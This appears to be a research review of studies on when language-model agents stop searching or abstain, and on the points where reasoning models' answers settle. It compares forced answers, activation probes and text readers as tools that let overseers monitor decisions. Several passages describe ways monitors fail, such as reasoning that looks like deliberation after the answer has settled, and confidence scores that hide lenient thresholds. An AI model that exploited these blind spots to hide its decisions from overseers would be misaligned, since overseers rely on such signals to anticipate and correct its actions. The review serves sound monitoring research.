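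The results depended on whether confidence was measured before or during Phase 4. GPT-4o's abstentions correlated at −0.69 with its Phase 1 confidence and at 0.63 with T, as expected if the two were separate inputs. With confidence measured in Phase 4, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. By then the instruction had already affected the confidence scores. A monitor reading these scores at the moment of choice couldn't tell a well-supported answer from a lenient threshold, and a monitor that reads evidence and urgency as a single sum has the same problem.

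In every phase, answering and abstaining both ended the trial. The model could never gather more information first, so the fitted threshold governs whether it answers, and we can't infer from it when the model would stop gathering information.

### Search agents with a broken tool

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents that option. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and the agent could search them, look up a keyword or finish with an answer. It could take at most eight actions, and running out without answering counted as a wrong answer.

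The researchers could make the search tool return paragraphs from a different question. In some runs it failed this way throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked for the first two results and then failed. Neither quitting at once nor persisting forever would therefore be a good policy.

After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether that result had been useful or useless. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the agent's later behaviour. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models called a relevant paragraph useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time, so the models weren't just calling everything useless.

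Yet five of the seven agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, each gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 question out of 292, and the much larger Qwen3-32B on 19 out of 284. On the remaining questions, the agents mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of the 284 questions on which it reached five useless judgments. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, because it often knew the answer from training.

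Continuing to search would be reasonable if the agents expected the tool to recover. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered now. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering now, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering now. Llama's own estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

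### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that eventually stops may be responding to accumulated failures or only to the passage of time. One test is whether its stopping hazard, the chance of answering now given that it hasn't answered yet, rises with the number of consecutive failures. This test is misleading when a tool fails from the start, because the number of failures then equals the number of results so far. A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action, whatever it had seen, scored +0.50 on such a measure.

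Zhang and colleagues solved this by comparing different histories at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, but an earlier one useful),

averaged over decisions made after three to six results. An agent that always answers after five results does so in both groups, so its Δ is zero. An agent that answers only after five useless results in a row behaves differently. After the fifth result, it answers every time in the first group and never in the second, which gives a difference of 1 at that step. At the earlier steps the difference is zero, and the simulated version of this agent had an average Δ of +0.38.

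The table shows Δ for the four general-purpose open-weight models under different conditions. The rule in the last two columns was to answer after five useless results in a row.

| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule stated in prompt | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
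| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

An agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative Δ isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore fitted a second model that separated the effect of earlier useful results from that of each further useless one. For the three smaller models without help, one more result judged useless lowered the chance of answering by 1 or 2 percentage points. Under the enforced rule, it raised that chance by 15 to 17 points.

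The contrast between the unaided agents and the enforced rule held on 300 new questions, with Δ preregistered as the main measure. In a second task, checking factual claims, agents also rarely answered after judging five results useless. The pattern was somewhat weaker when the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic, which made its failures look more plausible. The models called these paragraphs useless 84% to 97% of the time and answered after five such judgments on 2% to 23% of questions.

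### What changed when agents stopped

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to Llama or Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but far too readily. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

Telling the agents their budget, with a counter of the actions remaining, had a clearer effect. When a tool was failing, the three smaller models gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the budget from 8 to 16 actions, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made roughly twice as many tool calls but were no more successful.

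Stating the budget raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate across all the tool conditions from 19% to 33%, a larger gain than the enforced rule produced. An overseer who saw only these success rates might conclude that the agent had learned to recognise a dead end, when it was answering because time was up.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt partly helped Llama and Qwen3-32B but not the other models. The researchers also showed the three smaller models their own running count of useless judgments at every step and asked them to choose between continuing and answering, but Δ stayed negative, between −0.14 and −0.24.

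Taking the decision to stop away from the agent worked. After five useless judgments in a row, the surrounding software removed the search and lookup actions, leaving only the option to finish. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open-weight models in the table and for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a tool that never recovered, Haiku's rate of correct answers rose from zero to 38%. Doubling the budget didn't change when the rule took effect.

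The Δ in the last column had to be positive, because the software made the agents stop. The gain in success is more informative, but it doesn't depend on the agent having especially good judgment. A crude detector, which called a result useless if it shared few words with the question, worked about as well.

The rule can also reduce success when its threshold doesn't suit the environment. The researchers had chosen a threshold of five using tools that recovered after at most three failures or not at all. When they tested tools that recovered after exactly five failures, the rule stopped retries just too soon, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%.

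### Claude Sonnet 5 and other partial exceptions

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence. Most of its useful-or-useless judgments weren't saved, so the 97% to 100% figure doesn't cover it and Zhang and colleagues couldn't calculate the usual Δ for it. Instead, they compared runs in which the tool had failed from the start with runs in which it had failed from the third result on, looking at the same step in both. Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start, with a 95% interval of 5 to 18 points. For Haiku, the difference was −2 points.

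Even so, Sonnet often kept going. Under the enforced rule, the software stopped it on 65 of the 100 questions with a permanently failing tool. Without the rule, Sonnet used its whole budget on 29 of those 65, while Haiku did so on 282 of the 284 questions where its rule fired. The Sonnet result comes from only 100 questions and an unplanned analysis, but it is a reason not to assume that stronger models share the smaller ones' failure.

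More reasoning did not produce the same improvement. When the tool failed permanently, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions with its thinking mode on and 11% with it off. But with thinking on, it also answered before getting any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. Its Δ was +0.01, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.17, so thinking made it quicker to answer but not clearly more responsive to the failures.

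Search-R1, an open-weight model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, did no better. With a failing search tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one.

### Why the two findings differ

In the abstention experiments, the model makes only one comparison. Everything relevant is in the prompt, the model computes its scores once, and low confidence directly favours the option to abstain. A search agent has to combine judgments from several steps and base its next action on the result. A model could abstain well without being able to do this.

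The agents failed even with the running count in front of them, so poor memory is not the whole explanation. Choosing whether to continue or answer then took little more than a single comparison, but they still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. They seem to miss the step from "this source has failed five times" to "so I should stop using it".

The two tasks also require different kinds of threshold. A paragraph about an unrelated subject gives the agent no evidence about the answer, so its confidence in its best guess should barely change. An agent that answers only once it is, say, 70% confident would therefore keep searching forever if the source returned only such paragraphs. It would also answer more often after a useful result, which would make Δ negative. On this reading, a model could have a confidence threshold and still behave exactly as Zhang's agents did.

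Such an agent doesn't lower its confidence threshold over time, though lowering it is best when a problem may be hopeless, as when a tool is failing. But a fixed threshold can't explain everything the agents did, since Llama usually kept searching even when answering was the better choice by its own estimates.

The prompts differed too. Kumaran and colleagues told their models that it was better to be safe than sorry, and offered abstention as a numbered option. Zhang and colleagues' basic search prompt mentioned neither the budget nor the penalty for leaving a question unanswered. Their later conditions supplied this information, but the smaller models still didn't stop based on the evidence, so the difference in prompts can't be the main cause.

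The comparison is weaker because no model appears in both studies. The abstention results cover four models, with 27 billion to 671 billion parameters where the size is known, answering multiple-choice questions in a single step without written reasoning. Most results in the search study come from open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, working with small collections of text and at most 16 actions. Neither study tested an agent deciding whether to do something irreversible. A simple test would be to run the same model on both tasks and see whether it can have a confidence threshold and still fail to stop searching.

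### Training a model to recognise when it has enough

Training might make agents stop based on the evidence even if prompts don't. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to decide when a medical conversation contained enough information for a diagnosis. At each turn, the model read the questions and answers so far and chose to continue or stop. When it stopped, a separate model made the diagnosis.

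They first tried ordinary fine-tuning on examples of when to stop and when to continue. In three example conversations, the fine-tuned model grew more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Longer conversations usually do contain more information, so the model could easily learn to use length as a shortcut. The time-matched contrast was designed to detect this same confusion between evidence and time.

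To remove the shortcut, Liu and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical conversations. In the first conversation of each pair, the patient's last answer raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and the right decision was to stop. In the second, they replaced only the last question and answer with less helpful ones, so that the success rate was below 30% and the right decision was to continue. Both conversations had the same length, so length could no longer predict the right decision. The researchers also added written explanations of why each decision was right.

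Models trained on these pairs became much more likely to stop just after the decisive answer. On 102 test conversations built in the same way, the original 3-billion-weight model made the right decision 57% of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 85%, but training on pairs with explanations raised it to only 66%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without explanations had overfitted to this type of example, because a new classifier trained on the models' activations did better with the one that had learned from explanations. Their test used only about 30 conversations.

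The full method also stopped at better moments than a rule that always asked a fixed number of questions. It kept a smaller advantage on skin conditions that were not in its training data. In mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way reached higher accuracy with fewer reasoning tokens.

Training can therefore make stopping depend on content, at least in small models and narrow tasks. Whether the medical model learned to accumulate evidence is less clear. Every stopping example in its training data depended on a single decisive answer, so the model may have learned to spot that answer. A patient who gives ten weak hints but no decisive answer would be a better test of accumulation.

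### Settling on one peer too early

An agent can also stop exploring far too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents. The model wasn't told that one answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. In each of 50 rounds, it saw how often it had used each agent and how well each had done, then chose one for the next question.

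Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. Over 30 runs, the number of times each model chose the better peer clustered near 0 and 50. In many runs, the model settled on the worse peer. A standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the scores of options it has rarely tried chose the better peer much more consistently.

A few rounds provide very little evidence about which peer is better. After three questions to each peer, the worse one has the better record 25% of the time, and the two are tied 31% of the time. Even after 25 questions each, the better peer is ahead only about three times in four. Staying with the worse peer for all 50 rounds means about five fewer correct answers on average. That loss is small in this experiment, but it would grow with the gap between the peers and the importance of the task.

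Choi and colleagues call this premature commitment, but sticking with one peer doesn't prove that the agent has stopped responding to new evidence. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on always picks the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance that the better peer fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The better peer's success rate then stays at zero, and the other's can never fall to zero, so the agent never goes back. It still compares the two rates every round and would switch if the better peer's rose above the other's, but that rate can't change because the agent never picks that peer again.

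An auditor could distinguish the two cases by editing the history so that the neglected peer looks better. If the agent switches, it had stopped collecting evidence but was still open to it, and a few forced trials of the neglected peer might be enough to correct it. If it doesn't switch even when the edited history overwhelmingly favors that peer, it has committed in the strict sense.

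## Locating the point in a chain of thought where the answer settles

People and animals often settle on a choice before they act on it, and a reasoning model may do the same. It could write another page after its answer has stopped changing, and that page would look like deliberation to an overseer. To find out when the answer settles, researchers interrupt the chain of thought at many points and make the model answer immediately. This forced answer often changes abruptly at a single sentence. It is harder to show that the model is committed after that sentence, meaning that nothing further would change its answer.

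### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after every sentence. At each cut they ended the model's thinking, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer. A chain of 40 sentences gives 41 forced answers, including one with no reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the same method to track how the answer changes.

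The confidence of each forced answer is the probability the model gives to the answer's first token. Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and its confidence with all of its reasoning. They say the model has no guess when its confidence is below the threshold, and has either an intermediate guess or its final one when its confidence is above it. They compare each forced answer with the model's final answer, so the method shows when an answer settles, not whether it is right.

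They kept only traces (recorded chains of thought) in which reasoning made a clear difference, dropping those where the model was already right without reasoning or where the full reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the confidence measure can't distinguish such answers. For example, 420 and 49 can both begin with the token "4".

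### One sentence makes most of the difference

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b shows the pattern most clearly. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, its confidence was nearly always close to its starting or final level. Across 3,119 traces, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In the traces they kept, confidence stayed above the halfway threshold from that sentence on.

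If the log-odds of the final answer instead climbed steadily, by 1 with every sentence, the probability would rise by at most about 24 percentage points in one sentence and by nearly 20 in the next. For the largest rise to be 4.6 times the second largest, the log-odds would have to climb by at least 3.4 per sentence. That multiplies the odds by 30 each time, so even a steady climb would take the probability from 1% to 99% in about three sentences.

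*Oops, Wait* (2026) had already reported sudden jumps of this kind, found with the same sort of truncation.

The position of the jump depends mostly on the model. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the jump, many traces passed through one or more confident wrong guesses. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, those with an intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same intermediate guesses, which suggests that these are real stages in solving it and not noise from the forcing.

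The wording of the reasoning gives little sign of the jump. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opened with words like "wait" or "but" at similar rates before and after it. In Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, about 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after the jump.

### Altering the numbers before and after the jump

If the answer has settled, errors introduced into the later reasoning should matter less than errors introduced into the earlier reasoning. To test this, Scalena and colleagues took gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and shifted a fixed share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5. They then forced an answer and checked whether it matched the original.

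| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the jump | Same answer, changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. When the researchers damaged the numbers before the jump, they also removed everything after it, leaving the model with only damaged working. When they damaged the later numbers, the model still had an intact copy of the working that led to the answer. Some of the gap would appear in any system that can look back at undamaged working.

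Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after the jump as epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. The table doesn't fully support this. When half of the numbers after the jump were changed and everything up to it was left intact, the model gave a different answer in 28% of runs. The later reasoning normally doesn't change the answer because it is consistent with it, but when the two conflict, the model sometimes follows the later reasoning.

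### Reading the jump from activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for live monitoring, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the jump from the model's activations. At the end of each sentence, the probe classifies the model as having no guess, an intermediate guess or its final guess. It raises an alarm after two "final guess" classifications in a row. The table gives results on MATH-500 problems not used to train the probes.

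| Model | Detected | Alarm too early | Missed | Exact sentence | Median delay, share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

In 10,000 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the probe would detect the jump in 9,200 and raise the alarm too early in 600. It would pick the exact sentence in 2,700, which leaves 6,500 detections that come after the jump. (The published percentages don't account for the other 200 or so.)

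Scalena and colleagues define a detection as an alarm at the jump or shortly after it. But each model's detected, early and missed shares add up to roughly 100%, so "detected" seems to include any alarm after the jump, however late. The median delay is 19% or 30% of the trace, which is not short. Gemma's figures are also uncertain, because an appendix lists 95% detected and none missed for what appears to be the same probe on the same problems.

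A late alarm can still be useful if the model keeps writing. On the median gpt-oss-20b trace, 35% of the reasoning remained when the probe fired. Early alarms are the greater worry on unfamiliar tasks. The probes were trained only on MATH-500, and on the three other problem sets they fired early on 3% to 20% of gpt-oss-20b traces. Scalena and colleagues warn that cutting reasoning short on such an alarm may be unacceptable when individual answers carry high stakes.

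A probe can also read something that the model doesn't use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that accurately read the carried digits while a 7-billion-weight model added numbers. But when Dalton swapped the carry information between pairs of problems, the fully trained model gave the answer predicted by the swap in only 12.5% of 64 cases. Replacing whole activations near the relevant step never produced the predicted answer.

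The causal evidence is better for the answer itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the direction associated with the answer token from a model's activations. In the most affected case, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one reasoning task, this switched 55% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model therefore uses that direction to produce its answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the answer has settled once the direction becomes active.

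### What a reader of the text would miss

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how much earlier a model's answer can be decoded from its activations than from its written chain of thought. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions and predicted each model's final choice in three ways. The first used a probe on the activations so far, and the second used forced answers. For the third, another language model read the chain of thought so far and named the option it pointed to, if any.

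On MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise, using a score that is 0 when the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, this score was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

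In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% before the reasoning began and never dropped below that. One of these traces was for a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer for Python 2. At step 38 the model's text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. The probe's confidence can therefore be high well before the model changes its answer.

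The text is of some use as a guide to uncertainty. Steps containing backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation were about twice as common in traces where the probe's confidence was lower. Their timing was less informative, because they tended to follow a shift in the probe's reading in some cases and precede it in others, and the pattern changed with the window size Boppana and colleagues used.

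The gap between the probe and the reader needs careful interpretation because Boppana and colleagues set up the reader to report what the text indicated, not to work out the answer itself. A well-informed person could often predict the answer to an easy question without seeing any reasoning. Early decoding therefore shows that the answer is predictable before the text indicates it, but not that the model would have kept that answer despite strong contrary evidence.

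Boppana and colleagues found that when the answer settles depends on the question's difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that it depends mainly on the model. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, which removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers.

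### Is the jump a decision boundary?

Scalena and colleagues locate the jump at the largest rise in the whole trace, so nobody can identify it until the trace is over. Every trace has a largest rise, even one that climbs smoothly, so the evidence for a sudden change is the factor of 4.6, which comes from a filtered sample. The filter requires confidence to rise by at least 50 points, which guarantees a large climb somewhere in each trace. It also removes traces in which the model had its answer from the start, and by the probe's reading these were about 41% of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. Another problem is that shared first tokens affected 57% of Gemma's traces on the competition questions.

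Forcing an answer may also create the commitment it is supposed to measure. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, cut 160 chains of thought short and closed the thinking, but left out the phrase that prompts an answer. In 69% of cases the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens, and it tended to go back to reasoning. When it did answer, its answer matched the forced one 82% of the time. The forced answer is therefore usually a fair guide to the answer the model would give if it were ready, but in most cases it wasn't ready. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their conclusions to the answer a model would give if forced.

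In mathematics, a jump in an answer's probability may show only that a calculation is finished. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. If it can't do the multiplication without writing out the steps, the probability of 408 stays low until the last step, even though the earlier steps are all necessary, and then rises to nearly 1. The model has not compared 408 with any other option, and it has no evidence threshold to cross.

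The jump also differs from the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision variable passes through the levels just below the boundary before reaching it. Those intermediate levels would let an overseer see a decision coming, but confidence in these traces mostly goes from low to high without stopping in between. A running total could still be building up in the activations, but there is no sign of one in the forced answers.

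Gemma also lacks the DDM's link between the boundary and the response. In the DDM, deliberation ends at the boundary, and only a short non-decision time follows. Gemma, however, writes more than three quarters of its reasoning after the jump. Luo and colleagues' rats also committed early in some trials, but they had to wait for the sound to end, while Gemma doesn't have to continue. The model's reasoning therefore stops for a different reason than its answer settles, and an overseer can't use the jump to tell when the model will act.

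*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports that confidence rises early when a model takes a shortcut and more gradually when its reasoning supports the answer. But a gradual curve doesn't prove gradual accumulation because, as with neurons, the average over many traces can look gradual even if every trace jumps.

### The answer now and the answer later

A forced answer shows what the model would say at this moment. An overseer usually wants to know what the model will say, or do, when it finishes. Zhou and colleagues separate these with two probabilities, both of which depend on everything the model has written up to step t:

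- Cₜ is the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to give it now.
- Fₜ is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct if it continues.

Zhou and colleagues call C the commitment, but it measures only how good the current answer is. A model with a high C could still change its answer.

C and F can be far apart, as the multiplication example shows. Before the model has written anything, its guess at 17 × 24 is probably wrong, so C is close to 0. But it will almost certainly finish the calculation correctly, so F is close to 1. When it writes 408, C rises sharply but F hardly changes.

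Choosing the best moment to stop a model requires comparing the chance that its current answer is right with the chance that its final answer will be. Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would gain 25 percentage points of accuracy in the first and lose 25 in the second. A perfect forecast of the final answer's accuracy would be 50% for both, so it can't be used on its own to decide which chain to stop.

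### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

F can change as the model writes, but nobody who knows everything written so far can predict whether it will go up or down on average. To see why, let Y be 1 if the final answer turns out correct and 0 otherwise. Fₜ is the average of Y over all the ways the model might continue. Now sort those continuations by their next step. Within each group, the average of Y is what the forecast will be after that step, Fₜ₊₁. Averaging over the groups, weighted by how likely each is, must give back the overall average:

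E[Fₜ₊₁ | everything up to t] = Fₜ

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Informally, if you expect your forecast to be higher tomorrow, you should raise it today.

This is true even of a drift-diffusion model, in which the decision variable X drifts. Suppose the drift rate is 0.5, the noise is 1, the boundaries are at ±2, and an onlooker knows all of these values. At X = 0, the onlooker gives the upper choice an 88% chance. X has a 73% chance of reaching +1 before −1, which would raise the forecast to 97%, and a 27% chance of reaching −1 first, which would lower it to 64%. The weighted average of 97% and 64% is 88%, the same as the starting forecast, because the onlooker has already taken X's tendency to climb into account.

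The current answer has no such constraint, and C can improve or deteriorate predictably. When the model finishes, its current answer is its final answer, so C equals Y. The changes in C between now and the end therefore add up to Y − Cₜ. Averaged over all continuations, this gives

expected total change in C = Fₜ − Cₜ.

The difference between the two probabilities, Fₜ − Cₜ, equals the accuracy gained by continuing to reason, or lost if it is negative, so stopping now raises accuracy only when Cₜ is greater than Fₜ.

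The same proof works if Y stands for an action, such as deleting a database, instead of a correct answer. If a monitor's forecast of the deletion climbs from 10% to 20% to 30%, and the overseer can reliably predict that 40% comes next, the forecast at 10% was too low. A perfect forecast has no trend that the overseer could extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues caution that the result holds for a forecast that uses the full history. A probe that reads only the current activations can lose information, so its readings may drift predictably.

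### Climbs in the forecast

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated a quantity like F without forcing any answers. At each step of a chain of thought, they let the model continue 50 times and counted how often it reached the same answer as the original trace. They called a rise in this frequency sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it.

With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B reached its wrong answers gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. In 12%, the wrong answer was the likely outcome from the first step. With thinking off, models of this family reached wrong answers suddenly somewhat more often than gradually. So the jump that Scalena and colleagues found in forced answers isn't universal, though the studies measure different quantities in different models. A model's current answer can change abruptly while the probability of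 its final answer changes slowly.

A climb in these curves does not contradict the proof, because Du and colleagues looked only at traces that ended at the answer in question. Suppose the forecast for an answer is 50% and is equally likely to move to 80% or 20%. Of the traces that end at that answer, four in five pass through 80%, so their average forecast rises to 68%. Averaged over all traces, the forecast stays at 50%. As with the readiness potential, the build-up appears because the researchers selected traces by how they ended.

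The study also indicates how much is settled before the reasoning starts. With thinking on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward, compared with 24% with thinking off. In some of these responses, as in the multiplication, the model may not have the answer yet but be almost certain to reach it.

### A planted wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues then tried to separate C and F in a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on the larger model's outputs. At 90 points where the model's forced answer was correct, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the model had made an error and that the correct answer should be W, a wrong answer. At 60 of these points, W was an answer the model had given to the same problem in other runs.

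| | Forced at once | After further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no hint | 100% | 94.4% |
| Correct, with the hint | 32.2% | 93.6% |
| Answer is W, with the hint | 64.4% | 5.0% |

The hint changed most of the forced answers but almost none of the final ones. An overseer who relied on forced answers would have concluded that the model had abandoned a correct answer, when it was about to return to that answer. A monitor that predicts the final answer would have shown no change, which is a correct forecast but misses the temporary change.

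A vaguer interruption had less effect. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence saying an earlier step contained a mistake, without suggesting another answer, 91.7% of forced answers were still correct. The hint probably affected the forced answers largely because it put a specific number right before the request for one.

These results seem to meet the operational test for commitment, since the final answers were about equally good with and without the hint. But the model may have checked the hint and found it false, in which case a true correction could still have changed its answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need problems in which the inserted sentence is sometimes right, for example because it corrects a fact the model had misread.

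### How often a correct answer gets lost

Once the small model had reached a correct answer, it usually finished with one. For every chain of thought that gave a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens, Zhou and colleagues took the earliest point where it did so, regardless of how the chain ended. They ran four fresh continuations from each of the resulting 379 points. At 348 of them, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

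New continuations kept the correct answer only 48% of the time at the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, compared with 98% at the other 367. The forced answer at those 12 points was correct but had not settled. A monitor that checked only the current answer could not have distinguished these points from the rest.

Accuracy curves can make further reasoning look more harmful than it is. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers among chains still running fell by 8.3 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the chains that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished chains from the average lowered it by 16.8. The finished chains were mostly correct, and the ones still running had harder problems. A rule that knew the correct answers and stopped each chain at its best point would have raised the small model's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

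These experiments cover mathematics and models with at most 8 billion weights. Like those of Scalena and colleagues, they did not include agents that use tools. An agent makes many tool choices during a task, so there may be no single final answer to track. Even for mathematics, no one has yet directly tested whether the jump marks commitment. Researchers could insert the same strong and truthful correction just before the jump in some runs and just after it in others, then let the model finish without forcing an answer. If the jump marks commitment, the correction should change the final answer only when it is inserted before the jump.

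## Predicting an agent's actions before it takes them

An agent affects the world by calling tools, so the simplest thing to predict is whether it will call one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe can usually predict this before the model writes any reasoning. They conclude that reasoning models can choose an action first and deliberate afterwards. But a model could be just as predictable if it only leaned toward an action and would still respond to new evidence.

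### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Only some of the requests needed one of the available tools. After recording what the models did, they trained a separate probe at each of nine positions, from the last token of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning.

A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Before any reasoning, AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes at the start and end of the reasoning agreed more than 80%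 of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from uncertainty that thinking introduces. But a perfect forecaster who saw the prompt and everything written since could never get worse as the text grew, because they could always ignore the new text. Each probe reads the activations at only one token, so the dip may just mean that the relevant information was at other tokens.

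A probe might also succeed by picking up what the request is about rather than what the model will choose. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to read from a model's activations which of several tools a request called for. A separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. They then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice for the same request. In those cases, a reading based only on the request should match the model's actual choice no more often than its choice under the other order. There was clear evidence that the reading followed the choice in only one of the three models, Gemma 3 4B, where it matched the actual choice 172 times and the other one 75 times. The counts were equal for Qwen3-4B, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were 92 and 80, too close to pass the test set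 in advance.

A model can also represent that a tool would help but not call it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for predicting whether a request needs a tool, even when the model fails to call one. These scores are close to those for predicting the call itself. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses a better design, with separate probes trained for the need and the action.

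### A head start or a decision already made

Even if the probe does read the model's own inclination, the drift-diffusion model allows two interpretations. Suppose the boundaries are at ±2, the noise is 1, and reaching +2 produces a tool call. One model has a strong starting bias and begins at +1.6. Another has already reached +2 before it starts to reason. The chance of a tool call depends on the evidence that follows:

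| Drift rate after the start | Begins at +1.6 | Already at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 66% | 100% |
| −2 | 20% | 100% |

If later evidence usually agrees with the head start, a probe will predict both models' actions almost equally well. Telling the models apart requires later evidence that strongly contradicts the head start.

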